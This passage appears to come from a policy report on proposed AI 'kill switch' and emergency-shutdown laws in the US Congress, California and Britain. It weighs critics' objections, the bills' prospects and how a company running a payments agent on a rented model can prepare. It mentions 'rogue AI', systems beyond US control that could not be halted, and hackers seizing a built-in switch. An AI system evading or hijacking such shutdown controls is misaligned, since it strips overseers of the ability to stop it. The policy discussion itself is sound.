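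In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Business users have a more immediate worry. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch used too aggressively, or without clear standards, could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm. The 19 days in June make that worry credible, though the bill partly answers it, since developers might have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model.

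The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would let the developer decide whether to use the switch. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, tried to speed it through on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared the bill would create an open-ended duty that might cover search engines or software that checks drug prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds would exclude most medical software. But if such software ran on a covered model, doctors would still lose it when the developer shut the model down.

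Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that emergency shutdowns can help at several levels but warns against expecting too much of them. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, she says some AI systems run on computers that Americans don't control or that lie outside US jurisdiction. No American bill could guarantee that those systems would halt. The Indian Express (2026) adds that hackers might take over a switch built into a model. Neither objection is a reason for the manufacturer to give up its own switch, which only has to stop its own agent.

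The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the American bills aimed at companies that use agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bill's guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide which uses to accept. NIST's guidelines are normally voluntary, so the bill would probably give a CISO a standard without requiring the company to meet it.

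California Governor Gavin Newsom's order asks a panel to draft a safety guide and consider kill switches for advanced AI systems. About two years earlier, he vetoed a bill that would have required such switches. In Britain, an MP's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or its data centre. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone had compromised the technology and that it was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or endanger life.

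Any of the American bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and Lieu wants his passed before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and both parties are interested in AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and he has threatened to veto Democratic bills, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

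A company that rents a model can prepare for such a law without knowing whether it will pass. If a supplier moved its customers to an earlier model overnight, the payments agent might keep working on a version that the manufacturer had not tested with it. The gateway should therefore check which version answers each request and hold payments for approval when the version changes without notice.
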